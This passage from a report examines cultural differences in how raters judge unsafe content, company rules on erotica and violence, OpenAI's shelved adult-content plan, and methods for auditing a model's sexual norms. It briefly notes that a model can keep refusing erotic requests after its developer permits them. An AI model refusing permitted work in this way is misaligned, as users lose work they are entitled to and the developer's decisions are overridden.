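| Davani and colleagues | social media comments | 485 of 4,453 | 10.9% | 289 |
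| Jiang and colleagues | kinds of harmful content | 2 of 66 | 3.0% | 2 |

Roughly a tenth of the items in most of these datasets would therefore pass as safe if the pool lacked raters from one quadrant. In the four datasets that included raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries, they were usually the ones whose absence would have this effect. The paper's conclusion describes the figure as a tenth of *unsafe* items, but the calculation uses all items with enough ratings, including safe ones.

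The figure is also fragile. If two of three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of three in another does, S is about 0.64, so a difference of two votes is enough to pass the 0.5 threshold. Some items will pass by chance, and randomly shuffling the raters between quadrants would show how many. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, the average rate fell from about 10 per cent to 3 per cent. The rate could also be too low, because the score ignores items on which the quadrants split two against two.

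### Sexual and violent images

Saakyan and colleagues combine all topics in these rates, so the tenth is not specific to sex or violence. These topics can be examined separately in DIVE, whose 1,000 images include 300 that are sexually explicit, 250 that are violent and 450 that may be biased. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The raters were born in about 50 countries, but all lived in the United States or Britain.

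For each demographic group, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from its members and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would pass. For each type of image, women flagged 9 to 14 that men passed, or at most about 6 per cent. South Asian raters flagged several sexual and violent images that other people passed, while age made little difference for either type. The ethnic gaps were widest on biased images, where South Asian, Latin American and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that others passed.

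These people therefore disagreed less about sex than about prejudice, even though the researchers had favoured images that trained raters found hard to classify. DIVE was also one of the two datasets in which cultural zone added nothing to a model that already included age, gender and ethnicity. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap, so the ethnicity figures may already include part of the effect of culture. People who have moved to Britain or America may also have adopted local norms, or may never have shared the norms of the country they left. A comparison of raters living in Lagos, Jakarta and Stockholm could give very different results.

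In DIVE, five people trained in safety guidelines had already judged each image, and the researchers ran two image classifiers on the same set. The majority of the trained raters and both classifiers agreed that 51 of the 300 explicit images were unsafe (17 per cent), compared with 21 of the 250 violent ones (8 per cent). This difference would fit guidelines that are stricter about sex, but the explicit images may simply have been clearer cases. The researchers also did not record the trained raters' backgrounds, so nobody can separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the people applying them.

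*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of similar image-rating tasks, found that annotators often reported sexual violations although the users' prompts barely mentioned sex. An innocent prompt can produce an explicit picture, so these reports don't necessarily mean the annotators were prudish.

### Can models replace the raters?

Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, and companies already use models to grade replies. A model that could predict how different populations would judge a text might replace some of this recruitment. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on 7,119 items from three of their text datasets. They trained two small open models on the human ratings, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imagine a rater from each quadrant.

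They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses unsafe items or raises false alarms. A program that calls everything unsafe gets a score of

F1 = 2p ÷ (p + 1)

where p is the share of items that the quadrant really judged unsafe. If half are unsafe, that program scores 0.67 without reading anything. The models beat it on the chatbot conversations and the hate speech. On Davani and colleagues' comments, the only one of the three sets with raters from all four quadrants, they did not do so consistently. For two of the quadrants they did no better than the program, or worse.

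Rastogi and colleagues had similar trouble with images. When they told a small Gemma model to rate images as a person of a given age, gender and ethnicity would, its ratings correlated at only about 0.23 with those of real people in that group. Without the demographic description, the correlation was close to zero.

All of these models were small or lightweight. The much stronger models now available may do better, but their fairly good estimates of national survey averages don't show that they can predict how a group will react to a particular comment.

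A more modest use is to have a model pick out the items that need a diverse panel. Saakyan and colleagues trained models to tell culturally sensitive comments from ones that every quadrant considered safe. The better model scored 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67 from labeling every comment sensitive. Models trained on one dataset also did poorly on the others, so a developer would first have to pay for diverse ratings of its own material.

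### Country, values or instructions

Recruiting by country is the simplest way to widen a pool, because companies know roughly where their workers are. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing raters across the four quadrants as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. Country of birth may be a better guide than current address, since it predicted PRISM's safety ratings better. But countries explain only a small share of the variation. Raters from the same country often disagree, so one or two Egyptian raters are too few to represent Egyptian opinion.

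Davani and colleagues suggest paying more attention to raters' moral values, which vary within countries, but their own later analysis only partly supports this. In *D3CODE*, they sorted the participants into six groups with similar MFQ-2 answers, then divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio averaged about 1.2 for the eight regions and 1.0 for the moral groups, although the most cohesive group, at 1.46, was a moral one. So region was, on the whole, a better way to find like-minded raters than general moral values. For sexual content, a few direct questions about pornography, casual sex and homosexuality would probably work better than the MFQ-2 and take less time.

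In Davani and colleagues' study, differences between regions remained significant even when annotators were given a definition of offensiveness. Half of the participants received instructions that defined extremely offensive language as rude or vulgar words meant to insult a particular person or group. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, about a fifth lower.

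The gap between women's and men's ratings also depends on how the question is worded. Rastogi and colleagues asked people how harmful they found an image, and then how harmful others would find it. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man 55 per cent of the time on the first question and 52 per cent on the second, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

Shared rules produce the least agreement among annotators on cases that depend heavily on culture. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asian languages and cultures, all checked their labels against the same 14 categories of harm. They agreed well on which items were safe or harmful, but much less on those labelled "sensitive". This is partly a result of the labelling method, because an item also received the "sensitive" label when the annotators could not reach a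 majority.

A company should check whether each rater answers consistently before it attributes disagreement between raters to culture. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This share is larger than the tenth of items that depended on a missing quadrant. Although the two figures come from different data, they suggest that careless or unstable ratings can distort a dataset at least as much as a narrow choice of countries.

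For sexual content, a mixture of firm instructions and personal judgements seems most sensible. Firm instructions suit questions where the company doesn't want a range of opinion, such as whether a character is a child or a scene depicts a real person. For a love scene between fictional adults, the company could collect personal judgements from raters in several countries and record each rater's own views, which would reveal disagreement that strict rules hide. If every annotator instead applies a rule that explicit scenes are unsafe, their labels will agree almost perfectly wherever they live, but the data will reflect the norm of whoever wrote the rule.

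## Who writes the rules on sexual content, and whose standards do they follow?

Company staff write the rules that annotators and models apply, and several companies restrict written sex scenes, even those between consenting adults. OpenAI has the fullest public record of how such rules are made. In October 2025 it announced that it would allow erotica for age-verified adults, and in March 2026 it shelved the plan. The reported reasons concerned children, emotional dependence and reputation more than any belief that erotica is degrading.

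### What the written rules cover

AI companies usually publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product, and customers who break it can lose their accounts. A model specification describes how the model should reply. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow such documents, explains that OpenAI's Model Spec includes sample replies and that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles.

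The two kinds of rules can differ on sex. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of people under 18, but not erotica about consenting adults. An adult who asks ChatGPT for a love scene therefore breaks none of these rules, even if the model declines to write it.

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec put erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and "extreme gore" under a single ban. It made the same exceptions for sex and gore, allowing both in scientific, historical, news, creative and other suitable contexts.

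On paper, OpenAI treated erotica and gore alike, but its wording was stricter about sex because it covered erotica of any intensity and only *extreme* gore. A mild scene meant to arouse the reader was banned, while a fairly detailed description of a stabbing was well within the limit.

The exception for creative contexts makes the rule harder to apply, because nearly all erotica is creative writing. In *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether the sentence meant that ChatGPT could now write sexual material, while another took it to mean that it clearly could not. An annotator applying the rule faces the same ambiguity and may settle it by personal taste.

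OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and described its reorganisation around five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" but nothing specific about erotica or gore. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The restriction on erotica has therefore probably survived in substance.

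According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms. This could matter for sexual norms, but it is unclear which norms are relevant to a question about a gay relationship when a product has users in both Stockholm and Lagos.

OpenAI has limited how far local norms can change its models' behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) allowed localisation to override only "guidelines", the lowest tier of rules, except where the law required more. The restriction on erotica and gore belonged to a higher tier, so under that version OpenAI could not relax it only for users in one country, such as Sweden.

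Other companies set different limits. The table gives their rules as of the dates shown. Companies revise these documents often, so some wording may have changed since.

| Rules | Erotica about consenting adults | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, February 2025 | not allowed, except in suitable contexts | extreme gore not allowed, with the same exceptions |
| Anthropic, usage policy, September 2025 | not allowed, including erotic chat | graphic violence and gratuitous gore restricted |
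| Google, Gemini app guidelines, 2024 | not allowed | not allowed if sensational, shocking or gratuitous |
| Meta, licence terms for Llama models, 2024 | no general ban | no general ban on depictions |
| xAI, acceptable use policy, January 2025 | no general ban, but no pornographic depictions of real people | no general ban on depictions |
| DeepSeek, terms of use, 2025 | not allowed, with sexual chatbots as an example | content that glorifies violence not allowed |

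Google's guidelines, like OpenAI's, were stricter about sex than violence. They excluded erotic content as such, but violence only when it was gratuitous or meant to shock. Meta's terms are hard to compare with the rest because they apply to models that anyone can download and adapt. Meta has separate rules for its own assistant.

Companies' rules on sexual content don't divide neatly by nationality. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies under the same federal law, yet Anthropic prohibited erotic chat while xAI sold it. xAI already offered sexualised chatbot "companions" by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The terms of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were closer to Anthropic's than to xAI's.

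Sex education gets less attention in these documents. OpenAI's exception for scientific contexts would cover an explanation of how contraception works, and Google made similar allowances for educational material. The rules are less clear for teenagers. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit exposing minors to "age-inappropriate" sexual content, and a cautious developer could apply that phrase to a 15-year-old's question about condoms.

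### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI had been considering whether to allow erotica for more than a year before it announced any plans. In the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, it instructed the model not to produce "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. GZERO Media reported that OpenAI's definition covered erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train, and the correct reply is a short apology and a refusal. OpenAI also wrote in the document that it was exploring whether to offer such content in age-appropriate settings.

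In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, which he presented as treating adults like adults. After the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, criticised the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults can watch freely but cinemas restrict for children.

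The feature did not launch in December as planned. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI delayed it twice. On 26 March 2026, the company confirmed a *Financial Times* report that the project was on hold indefinitely.

Reports gave several reasons for OpenAI's decision to shelve its erotic chatbot plans. Business Today (2026), summarising the *Financial Times*, reported that employees and investors feared unhealthy emotional dependence and the exposure of minors to explicit material. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely after pushback from staff and investors* (2026) adds that some staff thought the project conflicted with OpenAI's mission, and that investors saw a large risk to its reputation for little extra business. OpenAI also wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations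 before it decided.

OpenAI also had a business reason for shelving its erotic chatbot. The company was dropping projects that its executives considered peripheral (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026), and it closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week.

The age check was another obstacle. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. If a service with a million teenage users mistook a tenth of them for adults, it would offer erotica to 100,000 children. Axios does not break down the errors, though, and some may have been adults mistaken for children.

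OpenAI also had trouble training its models to write erotic content, which it had previously trained them to avoid, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The company had to keep illegal material out of the new training data as well. A model can therefore keep refusing erotic requests after its developer decides to allow them. Even if OpenAI's executives had all agreed that erotica was acceptable, its models might have gone on declining or softening requests for months.

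The plan had not resumed by late 2026. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reported that it still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions applied. The usage policies that took effect in November neither promise erotica for adults nor prohibit it.

### Separate rules for teenagers

While the adult plan stalled, OpenAI wrote much more detailed rules for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play under these principles.

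In March 2026 OpenAI released model policies for other developers who serve teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists graphic violence and graphic sexual content as separate topics of equal standing. The same list pairs romance with violence in "romantic or violent roleplay". This wording covers pretend romance even when it involves no sex, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about attachment as well as explicitness.

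A version of ChatGPT for teenagers followed in August 2026. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that this version has tighter limits on violence and on explicit sexual or graphic content. Elgan thinks this proves OpenAI could protect adults from harmful features but chooses not to. That argument is stronger for features that encourage overuse than for erotica, which adults may reasonably want and which ChatGPT already restricted for them.

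These rules treat sex and violence more evenly than the adult rules do. If OpenAI brought back its adult plan with a reliable age check, it would have two sets of rules, and researchers testing the model's sexual norms would need to state which kind of account they used.

### Child safety and non-consensual images

Child protection is the least contested reason for strict rules. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, and image generators can produce them. OpenAI commits in its usage policies to reporting apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation. In November 2026 the company began offering approved organisations a free tool that helps trained reviewers find such images, including AI-generated ones.

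Laws on minors' access to pornography also affect adults, because services must check who is an adult. Britain has required pornography sites to check ages since July 2025 under its Online Safety Act, and the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in June 2025. But the British Act's definition of pornographic content excludes text-only material. The age-check duty therefore gives AI companies good reason to be careful with explicit pictures in Britain, but it doesn't explain why a model would refuse to write a love scene there.

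Separate laws cover sexual images of real people who never agreed to appear in them, but not stories about fictional adults. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok showed how a scandal about consent can affect other kinds of sexual content. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress women in photographs and sexualise children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Pew found that Indonesians were among the people most opposed to pornography and that the British were far more relaxed about sexual matters, but authorities in both countries could object to images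 made without consent.

X then stopped Grok worldwide from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked it from generating such images where they were illegal. The second measure shows that a company can vary its rules on sexual content by country.

Axios reports that the episode alarmed OpenAI's investors, particularly because users could still make non-consensual images after xAI tried to fix the problem. OpenAI's plan was for consenting adults and raised different moral questions, but it carried a similar risk for investors of headlines about AI and sex.

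In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots. The rules had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules also covered pictures. If a user asked for a man disembowelling a woman, the model could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the model should deflect the request, for instance by showing her holding an enormous fish. In both cases the rules called for a milder substitute, which is a deliberate form of soft moderation.

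### App stores and payment companies

App stores and payment companies can restrict legal sexual content because consumer services can't easily do without them. Apple's App Store guidelines prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material, defined as explicit descriptions or displays intended to arouse. The word "descriptions" covers written erotica. Apple also restricts violence, but its rule targets realistic portrayals of people or animals being killed, maimed or tortured, and many violent games remain on sale.

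Payment companies have influenced how online stores handle adult games. In July 2025, Valve removed some adult games from its Steam store, and the smaller shop Itch.io hid its adult titles from search results. Both cited pressure from payment companies after an Australian campaign group had complained about games depicting rape and incest. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on lawful games, but Itch.io hid many legal titles that nobody had complained about, because hiding everything was quicker than reviewing each title.

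There is little direct evidence that an AI company has made the same calculation, though one plausibly might. The reported reasons for OpenAI's retreat concern investors, staff and minors, not Apple or the card networks. Those companies may have more influence over small developers, who have less bargaining power and may depend on sexual content for most of their income.

Demand for sexual content is also likely to go to small developers. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that large companies with business customers would stay out of erotica and that more entrepreneurial firms would take it up. If so, anyone who measures sexual norms only in the best-known assistants will miss the products that people use for sexual content.

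### National standards in a global product

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing violent or obscene content, among other things. When a Chinese company releases a model for download, a user in Brazil can run it without the company's filters, but the model keeps any reluctance to write such content that it learned in training. That reluctance appears uneven, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of Lai's sensual scenes while promising to keep things respectful.

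American standards have a wider reach because so many people abroad use American assistants. Some of these standards are uncontroversial in substance. For example, OpenAI treats everyone under 18 as a minor and sends its reports of child abuse material to an American organization wherever the user lives.

Altman's comparison with R-rated films is more specifically American. A board run by the US film industry assigns the R rating, and Price and colleagues found that American ratings give unusual weight to sex and little to violence. A Swedish company making a similar comparison might have had in mind a system that gives more weight to violence than to sex. Altman was making a point about adults' freedom and may not have meant the analogy so precisely, but a rule-writer who used R-rated films as a guide would adopt the American priorities along with the age limit.

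Apple also applies the App Store's definition of pornographic material both in countries where few people object to pornography, such as Japan, and in those where most do. As a private American company, it can impose this strict standard without the support of law or majority opinion in the user's country.

OpenAI's first Model Spec listed compliance with applicable laws separately from the rule against NSFW content, so the restriction applied even where such content was legal. A company that instead followed each country's law on sexual content would have to know where its users are and explain why a scene is available in Germany but not in India. A single cautious rule restricts people in permissive countries even though their law does not require it and most of their neighbours would not demand it.

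### What happened when OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the company's rules with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, many of whom favoured allowing erotica. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

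The participants did not read the Model Spec. The consultation worked in four steps.

1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt it produced four replies: three written to represent different realistic opinions, and one from GPT-4o.
2. Each participant ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
3. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.
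4. Researchers compared the two rankings, looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned these into proposed changes. Staff then decided which proposals to accept.

Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so sexual content was one of the few subjects on which participants' preferences clearly differed from OpenAI's rules.

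Two summaries of OpenAI's consultation, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and one by OwnYourAI, report that many participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not adopt that change then, though it did revise its guidance on political content. It updated the Model Spec in September 2025 with clarifications based on the consultation, and Altman announced the plan to allow adult content the following month. The consultation may not have led to the plan, since OpenAI had been considering the idea since 2024.

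OpenAI had a fair reason for caution, because participants judged each reply in isolation. The company's example was that they could favour erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone who prefers to read the explicit scene may still oppose offering it to everyone with a ChatGPT account. It would be better to tell participants about the age check and its error rate, and then ask whether the company should offer such scenes.

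The sample is also too small to reveal national differences. Excluding the Americans, it had roughly 670 people from 18 countries, an average of about 37 per country. A few dozen English-reading volunteers per country could not reliably have reproduced even the wide gap Pew found between Kenyans and Japanese on pornography, and the Kenyan volunteers were probably more permissive than the Kenyan public. The support for erotica is therefore weak evidence of what people around the world think, though it is good evidence of what these participants think.

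The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflected the participants' views. GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, and its judgments may have matched the participants' partly for that reason. On vague rules, such as the one on erotica in creative contexts, its judgments also depended on its interpretation of the rule.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up in which participants rated possible features of a reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), using prompts from the original consultation. The ratings could help explain people's choices. For example, they could distinguish a person who wants explicit detail from one who only dislikes being lectured, even though both might put the same reply first in a simple ranking.

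Anthropic has also drawn on public input. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and its partners asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a model should follow, then trained a model on the result. The exercise dealt with general principles and included only Americans, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would want different rules on sex.

### Restrictive norms or fear of risk?

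Strict rules could come from people who disapprove of erotica or from people who fear it will harm the company. In OpenAI's case, the second explanation has more support. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals in the October 2025 Model Spec. It again included keeping its "license to operate" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it also wrote that it did not want to adjudicate morality broadly. It published that piece the day before it confirmed that the adult plan was on hold.

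Companies have an interest in describing themselves as neutral, so these statements are weak evidence on their own, but the company's behaviour is consistent with them. The chief executive publicly defended erotica for adults and gave a launch date. According to the reports, investors then objected on the grounds that the possible damage outweighed the income. If purity norms had been the main obstacle, the company's leadership probably wouldn't have announced the feature at all.

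The staff's objections don't fit either explanation well. Some employees opposed the plan because they thought sexual or romantic attachment to a chatbot would be bad for people. That is a moral objection, but it concerns harm to users and could apply equally to a chaste romance. Two weeks after Altman's announcement, OpenAI added a Model Spec section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance.

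Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, drew the same distinction. In a post quoted by 404 Media, she wrote that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, and that the relationships were more worrying because they could make users vulnerable to the company. That concern may help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused Lai's request to plan a romantic date. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's usage policy also ruled out sexually explicit content in general, which would cover a sex scene in a novel.

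Outside pressure may still bring restrictive norms into a company's rules. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation responded to Altman by opposing erotic role-play with chatbots, even for adults. If a company gives in to such a campaign, its motive may be to avoid bad publicity, but the standard it adopts is still the campaigners'.

The most direct evidence of whether norms or risk motivated a restriction would be internal records from before the lawyers and investors got involved. If early drafts of the rules already excluded erotica and their writers called it degrading, norms would be the better explanation. Risk would be the better explanation if the early drafts allowed erotica and the restriction appeared after a legal review.

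A company could also ask the people who write its rules the questions that Pew asks the public. If they are as relaxed about pornography as the Japanese, but their rules are stricter than most Kenyans would want, their personal views can't be the cause of the strict rules. The survey would have to be anonymous, since employees may hesitate to tell an employer that they enjoy erotica or find it disgusting.

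A reliable age check would provide another test, because it would remove one of the main reported obstacles. This test has not yet been possible at OpenAI, whose age prediction made too many mistakes. Even with a perfect check, continued refusal could reflect concern about emotional dependence. A request that involves no relationship with the chatbot, such as a novelist's request for a scene between two married characters, would therefore be more informative.

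xAI provides a partial comparison already. It sold sexual companions under the same American law that applied to OpenAI, so federal law did not force OpenAI to keep its restriction. But the two companies also differ in their customers, investors and leadership, and any of these could account for the difference. Comparing the same company before and after a change of owner, or its consumer app with a private service for verified adult publishers, would leave fewer alternative explanations.

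## How can a cultural skew in sexual norms be audited?

An auditor has to test a model itself to find out whose sexual norms it follows, because a model can keep refusing what its company's written rules allow. The auditor can use simple arithmetic to compare the model's survey answers with those of several populations, but the result depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks and how. Testing what the model will write is harder, because requests for sex scenes and requests for violent scenes usually differ in much more than their subject.

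### The steps of an audit

A basic audit has seven steps.

1. Choose the items. Questions from an existing survey come with human answers for comparison. The set should include acts on which countries disagree, such as homosexuality, and some on which they mostly agree, such as violence against other people.
2. Choose the populations. These should run from permissive countries to strict ones, with groups inside each country where the survey allows it.
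3. Choose the behaviours. Stated judgements, attributed judgements and conduct need separate prompts and separate scores.
4. Ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time, with the settings that ordinary users get.
5. Vary the presentation. Reverse the order of the answers, ask for a number and then for words, change the instructions around the question, and use the populations' own languages.
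6. Record every refusal and evasive reply.
7. Compare the model with each population, and report how far the result moves when the wording, the items or the sample of replies changes.

The auditor should write this plan down before seeing any results, because someone who tries every choice of wording and items can find one that supports almost any conclusion. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recommends registering the plan in advance for this reason, as many social scientists now do.

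Each question needs to be asked more times than it was in most earlier studies. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 of these studies, which typically collected between one and ten replies per question. In Libovický's tests, comparisons of averages stabilized after about 100 replies, and comparisons of whole distributions needed several hundred.

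When varying the presentation, an auditor should keep the survey's own words and change what surrounds them. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked models about "the role of God" because one model had refused the original question about how important God is. The reworded question was the least reliable of their ten items. When they restored the original wording, it ranked sixth least reliable, and the refusals reappeared. With Pew's survey, the auditor should try both "morally wrong", the American wording, and "morally unacceptable".

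Translations need the same care. Libovický had native speakers correct machine translations against the survey's official versions in German and Czech.

How an auditor handles refusals can greatly change the result. Suppose a model refuses to rate homosexuality in 40 of 100 runs and answers 10, meaning full acceptance, in the other 60. An auditor who drops the refusals will report an average of 10 and no disapproval. But if every refusal concealed disapproval, the true disapproval rate would be 40 per cent. An honest auditor would report both disapproval rates, 0 and 40 per cent, along with the refusal rate.

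Replacing missing answers with guesses is no better. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad inserted a neutral answer as an illustration, the model's position was closest to those of countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They warned against using that position because it depended partly on the inserted answer.

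### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure is the mean absolute distance. For each item, the auditor takes the gap between the model's figure, m, and the country's figure, c, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and averages the gaps over n items:

mean distance = (|m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |mₙ − cₙ|) ÷ n

The result is in the same units as the survey, so it is easy to interpret. But when it compares average ratings, it doesn't capture how much people's answers vary. If half the people in a country rate homosexuality 1 and half rate it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 also averages 5.5, so its distance from that country is zero, even though nobody there gave either answer.

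Haslett and colleagues subtracted the average from each set of ratings, then compared the two sets using cosine similarity. This shows whether the model and the country rank the acts in the same order and with similar relative gaps, but not whether one is stricter overall.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares whole distributions of answers. Let P be the model's distribution, Q the country's, and M the average of the two. Then:

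Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's share in the first distribution times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its share in the second. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Comparing each side with the average keeps the distance finite, whereas KL alone becomes infinite if people give an answer that the model never gives.

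This distance would catch the model that alternates between 5 and 6, giving it the maximum score of 1, but it ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 both get that maximum score. The Wasserstein distance corrects this by measuring how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, which is one point for the first model and nine for the second. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used it for questions with ordered answers.

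The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Libovický compared two common measures, the squared difference between averages and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, across four small models and several ways of prompting them, and found that the two correlated at only 0.47.

### A worked example with Pew's figures

Suppose a model calls affairs morally unacceptable in 80 per cent of runs, pornography in 30 per cent and homosexuality in 2 per cent. The table compares these rates with the percentages of adults in four countries who gave the same answer to the Pew Research Center. The last column gives cosine similarity to the model after subtracting each row's average.

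| | Affairs | Pornography | Homosexuality | Mean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 80 | 30 | 2 | | |
| Sweden | 77 | 36 | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Germany | 55 | 28 | 5 | 10 | 0.99 |
| United States | 90 | 52 | 39 | 23 | 0.99 |
| Nigeria | 83 | 85 | 96 | 51 | −0.86 |

The gaps for Sweden are 3, 6 and 3 points, an average of 4. That is the smallest average among the 24 countries with figures for all three items. Australia and the Netherlands are next, tied at about 8.

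Cosine similarity barely separates the first three countries. Americans condemn all three acts more often than the model does, but they rank the acts in the same order with similar relative gaps, so they score as high as Germans. An auditor who reported only this measure could describe the model's norms as American, German or Swedish. With only three items, a high score can also easily occur by chance.

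The choice of items matters even more. On the affairs item alone, Sweden and Nigeria are each 3 points from the model, and Poland is closest, with a gap of zero. Most people in both permissive and strict countries disapprove of affairs, so a match on that item doesn't show which kind of population the model resembles.

Adding an item can also change which country the model appears closest to. Suppose the auditor adds marijuana to cover purity norms beyond sex, and the model condemns it in 20 per cent of runs. In Sweden, 59 per cent of people call marijuana unacceptable, so the model's mean distance from Sweden rises from 4 to 13. Australia becomes the closest country at 7, even though the model's answers about sex haven't changed. A claim about sexual norms should therefore rest on sexual items, and the auditor should publish the gap for each one and repeat the calculation with each left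 out in turn.

The comparison has a deeper problem. Sweden's 77 per cent is the share of adults who condemn affairs, while the model's 80 per cent is how often one program gave that answer to the same question, which depends partly on its temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the model would give its most likely answer every time. If the variation between runs came only from chance, the invented model would then condemn affairs in 100 per cent of runs and the other two acts in none. Its distance from Sweden would rise from 4 points to 21, even though its most likely answer to each question had not changed.

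Chance also limits precision. For a share p and n independent runs, the usual margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 100 runs, the 80 per cent figure for affairs has a margin of about 8 points either way. The range from 72 to 88 per cent includes the figures for 12 of Pew's 25 countries.

More runs would shrink that margin, but not the uncertainty about wording. The auditor can include this uncertainty by using a bootstrap. This involves drawing a new set of wordings at random from those in the audit, allowing repeats, and recalculating the distance, many times over. The range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results shows how much the distance depends on the choice of wordings. If Sweden is the closest country in nearly all draws, the auditor can report that result with some confidence.

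### How unstable are the answers?

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on this instability. They asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, with 30 versions of the surrounding instructions and ten repetitions of one version, then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repetitions + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

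A ratio above 1 means that the model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations (42 per cent), and above 2 in 14 of them. Even GPT-4o, a large commercial model, exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on two.

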